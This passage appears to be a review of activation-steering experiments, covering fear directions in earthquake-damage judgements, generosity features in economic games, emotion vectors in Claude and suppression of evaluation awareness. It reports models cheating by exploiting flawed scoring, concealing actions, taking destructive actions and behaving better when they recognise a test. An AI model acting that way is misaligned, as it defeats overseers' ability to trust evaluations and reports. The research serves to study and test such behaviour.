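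Another experiment kept the task the same but changed which labels stood for which answers. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not reverse when the labels changed, and part of it stayed attached to the old label. The steering vector therefore seems partly to promote particular words rather than the answer the task now requires.

The steering vector that produced the target bit in the quaternion task was also a Function Vector. It and the register edit had fairly similar success rates, but the steering vector changed the activation by 2.19 times as much, and at most 13.4 percent of that change's squared length lay in the register's subspace.

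### Distance, dose and context

Researchers can easily report an edit's length relative to a typical natural change at the same place, and doing so would have immediately revealed the problem with the Function Vectors. It would not reveal the two-coordinate illusion, because that edit has a length of √2, which is less than the natural difference of 2 between donor and recipient. Researchers therefore also need to measure the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural ones, and compare it with the same distance for natural activations left out of the comparison set.

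Grant and colleagues suggest a way to separate out the unnatural part of an edit. The researcher takes the natural activations closest to the edited one, finds the main directions in which they vary, and projects the edited activation onto those directions. The unnatural part is what the projection leaves out, and the researcher can test whether it affects the network's behaviour. The method is approximate and can miss dormant changes.

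Makelov and colleagues' comparisons directly test an edit inside a component such as a perceptron. If the edit works only with its disconnected part, and copying the component's whole activation has no effect, the component probably does not carry the state in ordinary runs. They recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because everything the network has computed at a token passes through it. This avoids the problem they identified but does not guarantee a natural activation, since Grant and colleagues found that edits there can also push activations outside their natural range.

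Researchers learn most from testing several doses, including the natural size, when they also record which units become active. Suppose an edit in the ReLU circuit adds *t* times the mean difference. In the first B case, the hidden third unit switches on once *t* exceeds 2/3, before either of the ordinary units. In the second case, the first unit responds immediately and the third switches on only when *t* exceeds 4/3. In that second case, an edit at *t* = 1 therefore uses an ordinary route, while an edit at *t* = 2 also uses the hidden route. The score rises in both cases, so researchers could not detect the change of route from the answers alone.

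An edit also needs to be tested in different contexts, because it can pass every test in one and fail in another. Researchers can't try every context, but they can choose ones where the proposed state should change the result, as with the changed labels. Contexts where the state should make no difference are also useful, because an unexpected answer may be the first visible sign of a dormant change.

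## Tests on emotion, generosity and evaluation awareness

Othello and the quaternion task have rules that determine what should follow from an edited state, but fear, generosity and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) do not, so the researcher has to argue which behaviours the state should affect. Sometimes there are reasons to make opposite predictions. Studies of people suggest that fear makes them see more risk, but also that it makes them want more evidence before they commit to a judgement. A frightened building inspector might therefore declare more buildings unsafe or fewer, and a researcher who would accept either result as an effect of fear has not tested whether the edited state acts as fear would.

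Researchers also have no ground truth for these states. They can check that a passage is in Swedish, but not that a network is afraid. The labels describe the inputs, such as photographs that people associate with fear or prompts that contain the word "generous". The name of an edit built from these inputs is therefore only a hypothesis about what the edit changes.

### Fear and unsafe buildings

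*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, while it judged buildings photographed after earthquakes. The model first wrote a report on the damage, then read it alongside similar cases and safety rules and labeled the building green (safe), yellow (restricted use) or red (unsafe). Without steering, it labeled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, and none of the 28 others.

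A model can miss unsafe buildings because it can't tell them apart from safe ones, or because it demands too much evidence before it says "red". Signal detection theory measures the first with sensitivity, *d*′, and the second with the decision criterion, *c*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, the share of unsafe buildings that the model labels red, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings that it labels red. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. A high *c* means the model labels a building red only when the evidence is strong.

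| | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower criterion | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Higher sensitivity | 84 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |

In this example, the hit rate rises from 50 to 84 percent in both cases, so only the false alarms show whether the model has become better at recognising damage or just more likely to say "red" whether or not there is damage.

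Zhou's fear direction is the difference between the model's average activations for photographs labelled as fear or threat and its average activations for neutral ones. Zhou added half of this difference to the activations at each of three layers. The added vector was about 7 percent as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Edit | Unsafe buildings labelled red (of 37) | Others labelled red (of 28) | Change in *d*′ | Change in *c* |
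|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | | |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | −0.49 | −1.52 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −1.63 | +0.81 |
| Random direction of equal length | 12 | 2 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

Adding fear mainly lowered the criterion. The apparent loss of sensitivity is much less certain. When there are no false alarms, *z*(*F*) is infinite, so Zhou adds half a case to each count and one to each total. If the unedited model had made a single false alarm, its *d*′ would have been 1.03, the same as after the edit, instead of 1.52. Adding fear would still have lowered the criterion by about 1.3. The figures for subtracting fear come entirely from the correction, because sensitivity can't be measured in a model that never says "red".

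The formulas can't show where in the system the change occurred, because making every building look somewhat more dangerous, including safe ones, has the same effect on hits and false alarms as lowering the threshold for "red". Zhou's other results suggest that the evidence changed. Steering only while the model wrote its damage report reproduced 94.4 percent of the rise in hits, compared with 5.6 percent for steering only during the final judgement with the report held fixed. Steering therefore shifted the criterion of the whole system, measured from photograph to label, but probably not a threshold in the final judgement.

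The reports' total severity score rose from 5.02 to 6.57 when Zhou added fear, but it also rose from 5.31 to 6.60 when Zhou subtracted fear and the red labels disappeared. Agreement on construction type, which fear would not obviously affect, fell to 27 of 65 buildings, although many reports did not follow the required format even without steering. These results look more like a broad change in how the model described buildings than a specific change in caution.

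### What the fear controls cover

Zhou's most thorough controls concern a different edit and a different task. Zhou selected 256 neurons that responded to fear and silenced them while the model named the emotion in photographs. Recognition of fear fell by 12.9 percentage points, and recognition of the other emotions hardly changed. There were four families of control neurons, with 20 draws each:

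- random neurons
- random neurons with the same number in each layer
- neurons from the same layers with similar average activity
- neurons chosen by repeating the whole selection on shuffled labels

None of the four families reproduced the effect, which is good evidence that the selected neurons help the model recognise fear in photographs. But silencing or amplifying those neurons in the building task added only one hit and one false alarm. The four families therefore don't test the direction that changed the building labels.

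For the fear direction, Zhou ran one random control at the strength used in the main test. Five more random controls, at twice that strength, raised the hit rate by 3.8 points on average and 10.8 at most, compared with 62.2 for the fear direction. But at that strength, the fear direction also badly damaged the model's ability to name emotions. A happiness direction, scaled to half of its own natural difference, added only one hit. These controls make it unlikely that just any push of similar size, or just any emotion, would have the same effect.

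The tests do not establish whether the direction represents fear. Zhou removed photographs of disasters and damaged buildings, which excluded 45 percent of the fear images, so the direction probably does not just detect rubble. It could still represent danger in a scene, or unpleasantness in general. The sadness direction was meant to test for general unpleasantness, but it made the model unusable on the emotion task at every strength tested.

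Zhou also compared steering with a simpler remedy, lowering the threshold on the model's output probabilities until it labelled 38 buildings red, as many as after steering. Steering had higher sensitivity (1.03 compared with 0.53), but with so few buildings, the difference was only three hits, 28 compared with 25.

### Generosity in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B divide $100 under prompts that differed in one word. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1 percent as a "selfish" one and 46.4 percent with neither word.

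They then used sparse autoencoders to find 2,048 features that distinguished the two prompts. Each feature also had to differ in the same direction across eight variations of the prompts, with other sums of money, other wordings and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", so the features don't depend on one particular word. The researchers sorted the features by the unrelated tasks that activated them. They found 328 that were more active on multi-step reasoning and 327 that were more active on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive.

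To test the features, they kept the generous prompt and gave each group the values it has under the selfish prompt:

| Features changed | Fall in giving (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning group | 10.3 |
| Quick-judgement group | 1.0 |
| Equal number of random unclassified features | 0.6 |

The reasoning group therefore accounts for about 38 percent of the 27-point gap between the prompts. The reverse edit, from generous to selfish, had similar effects in the opposite direction. The researchers drew the random features from the same 2,048, which is stricter than drawing them from the whole network, but they matched only the number of features, not their layers or the size of the change. The reasoning features are relatively common in layers 21 to 26 and the quick-judgement features in layers 13 to 20, so part of the difference may come from how close a feature is to the output.

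### Why sentiment is a useful but imperfect comparison

The prompts using "generous" and "selfish" also differ in tone, because one word is positive and the other negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the effects of patching features related to strategy and features related to sentiment. Patching the strategy features changed allocations substantially, while patching the sentiment features had little effect. This suggests that tone alone did not determine how much the model gave.

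The researchers classified each feature by the ten words it most strongly promotes in the output. Their list for strategy includes "0", "50" and "half", which are possible answers or close to them. One feature at layer 28, for example, mainly promotes "zero" and "0". Changing such a feature can change the answer directly, even if the feature has nothing to do with generosity. Features that matched both the strategy and sentiment lists counted as strategy, so no feature in the sentiment group has a listed answer among its top ten words. The comparison between the groups would be fairer without any features that promote a number.

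A push towards one number can't explain all the results. The researchers combined the changes in both groups of features into a steering vector and used it in other games, with prompts that did not mention generosity. In the trust game, a player can send money to someone who may return part of it. The model sent 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector added and 2.8 percent with it subtracted. The vector also raised contributions in a game with only $20 to spend, where "50" is not a valid answer.

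The result could still come from a preference for even splits or larger amounts. In the ultimatum game, the second player names the smallest offer they would accept, and adding the vector raised this minimum. Someone who wants an even split has a reason to demand more, but caring more about the other player gives no clear reason to do so. Even under the generous prompt, the average allocation stayed just below half, so "generous" may mostly have meant splitting equally.

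As a placebo test, the researchers applied the vector to three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answers hardly changed, which is evidence against the vector disrupting arithmetic in general. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a small intervention is less likely to change the model's answer when one option already has a high probability than when several are about equally likely. A more closely matched placebo would be a choice that has no correct answer and affects nobody else, such as how to divide 100 seeds between two identical fields.

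The design also doesn't show whether the edit changes generosity or how the model interprets its instructions. Replacing feature values from one prompt with those from the other may transfer the instruction to play a generous or selfish character. Steering under a neutral prompt doesn't rule this out, because the vector could supply the same instruction internally. Repeating the edit with features from another pair of characters, such as "patient" and "hasty", would measure how much of the effect any change of character produces.

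### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models. Its researchers built directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who felt each emotion. Adding the "desperation" direction made the model cheat more often on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were scored, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" direction also increased cheating, and the writing became agitated. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews this work and argues that the emotion labels may be wrong.

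The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety assessment of the model, extended the method to destructive actions, such as those an agent might take on a computer. Directions for positive emotions made these actions more common, and directions for negative emotions made them rarer. Directions for personality traits such as perfectionism also made them rarer. Peiris reports which way these effects went but not how large they were.

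The personality directions, which serve as a comparison with a related concept, weaken the emotional interpretation. If the "paranoid" and "perfectionist" directions both make the model stop and check, the shared cause may be a representation of a situation that calls for care. Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that emotion directions capture only the part of those representations that people describe in emotional language. On this view, desperation directions work because stories about desperate people are usually about people with no good options.

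Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Peiris reasons that if a desperation vector caused cheating by making the model desperate, it should also make the writing sound desperate. But a state can affect a choice without affecting tone. Peiris also finds it odd that directions for hope and satisfaction became active while the model presented an incorrect proof. That would be unsurprising if the model had no internal sign that the proof was wrong. The situational account is also hard to refute, because almost any behaviour can be described as a response to some situation.

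To separate the accounts, Peiris suggests measuring the emotion directions in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. The card analysed those episodes only with other tools, including sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion directions stay flat while the concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most serious behaviour. This measurement would show what the directions track but not what causes the behaviour. A causal test could use stories in which emotion and situation do not match, such as a calm character with no way out and a desperate one with an easy solution, and compare the edits that each produces.

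### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Editing evaluation awareness has a more practical purpose, because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this count is unreliable. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them without being asked in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent.

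Anthropic edited evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers steered along sparse autoencoder features and along differences between prompts such as "The following is a fiction scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The model then mentioned tests less often, and in some cases its misaligned responses became more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review, puts the rise at 0 to 8 percent. According to Yalvaçer in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also studied the effect of suppressing representations of being tested in Mythos Preview.

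A rise in misaligned responses could mean that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, but the edit could also have weakened its safety training directly or disturbed its judgement in general. gentic.news reports that in a later replication with GLM-5, an open-weight model, directions for unrelated concepts, including one about where things go on shelves, had effects as large as the directions for evaluation awareness. The change in behaviour in that experiment therefore can't be credited to evaluation awareness. The same may not be true of Claude, but the result shows that a test of this kind needs directions for unrelated concepts as well as random ones.

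The effect also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, while the effects on other models were mixed.

### A model trained to reveal its awareness

Researchers can create a kind of ground truth by training a model to signal the state being studied. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluation but not in ordinary use. Steering then made it behave during evaluation as it would in ordinary use.

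Donnelly and colleagues extended this approach to evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning. They then used the symbol to label each answer.

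The study does include a causal test. The researchers took the average difference between 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", and added it at six layers. The edit was 10 percent of the typical activation length per layer towards evaluation, and 12 percent towards ordinary use. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in percent, and compares the edit with stating the situation in the prompt:

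| Test material | No change | Edit: evaluation | Edit: ordinary use | Prompt: evaluation | Prompt: not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

General damage to the model could explain why the symbol became rarer, but is unlikely to explain why it became eight times as common on harmful requests. On a separate set of questions, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points with the edit towards ordinary use and 3.6 points with the other edit. The edits are also unlikely to have promoted the symbol directly, because the researchers computed the direction from the original model, before training gave the symbol its meaning. However, all five directions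 they compared concerned evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a direction for an unrelated concept would have had.

The same direction predicted the symbol no better than guessing when used as a readout just before the model began to reason. Its median score across four sets of prompts was 0.485, where guessing gives 0.5. The best readout of any kind scored 0.717. This is the reverse of the cases in which a state was easy to read but hard to edit, so a failed readout is weak evidence against a causal role.

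"Evaluation awareness" may also be too broad a name for what the symbol tracks. The symbol's appearance correlated with whether the original model had described the prompt as a test question (0.42), but not with whether it had suspected that the user meant to test it (−0.09). The symbol therefore mostly indicates that a prompt looks like an exam. The experiment measured the edit's effect on the symbol, so it doesn't show whether recognizing an exam-like prompt changes how safely the model behaves.

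### Using such edits as safety evidence

These edits are better than the alternatives in some respects. Telling a model that a scenario is real changes the input, and a suspicious model may treat the statement as another sign of a test. An edit leaves the wording of the scenario unchanged. If misbehaviour then rises from 0 to 8 percent, the developer learns that a fairly small internal change is enough to produce it, and has examples to investigate. This is a useful warning even if the edit is mislabelled.

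An unchanged result is much less reassuring. On exam questions, the edit towards ordinary use left the symbol in 90.6 percent of answers, although one sentence in the prompt removed it almost completely. If a developer used a similar edit in a safety test and saw no misbehaviour, the model might still have recognised the test. The developer would need a separate measure of awareness to find out, and the study's readouts were too unreliable to provide one.

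Developers should be even more careful about using the size of an effect to estimate how a model will behave in use. The 8 percent would be a fair estimate only if the edit removed evaluation awareness and changed nothing else. Developers can check this by applying the same edit to ordinary requests that the model already treats as real. Removing awareness should make little difference there, so any rise in misbehaviour would have to come from something else the edit does.
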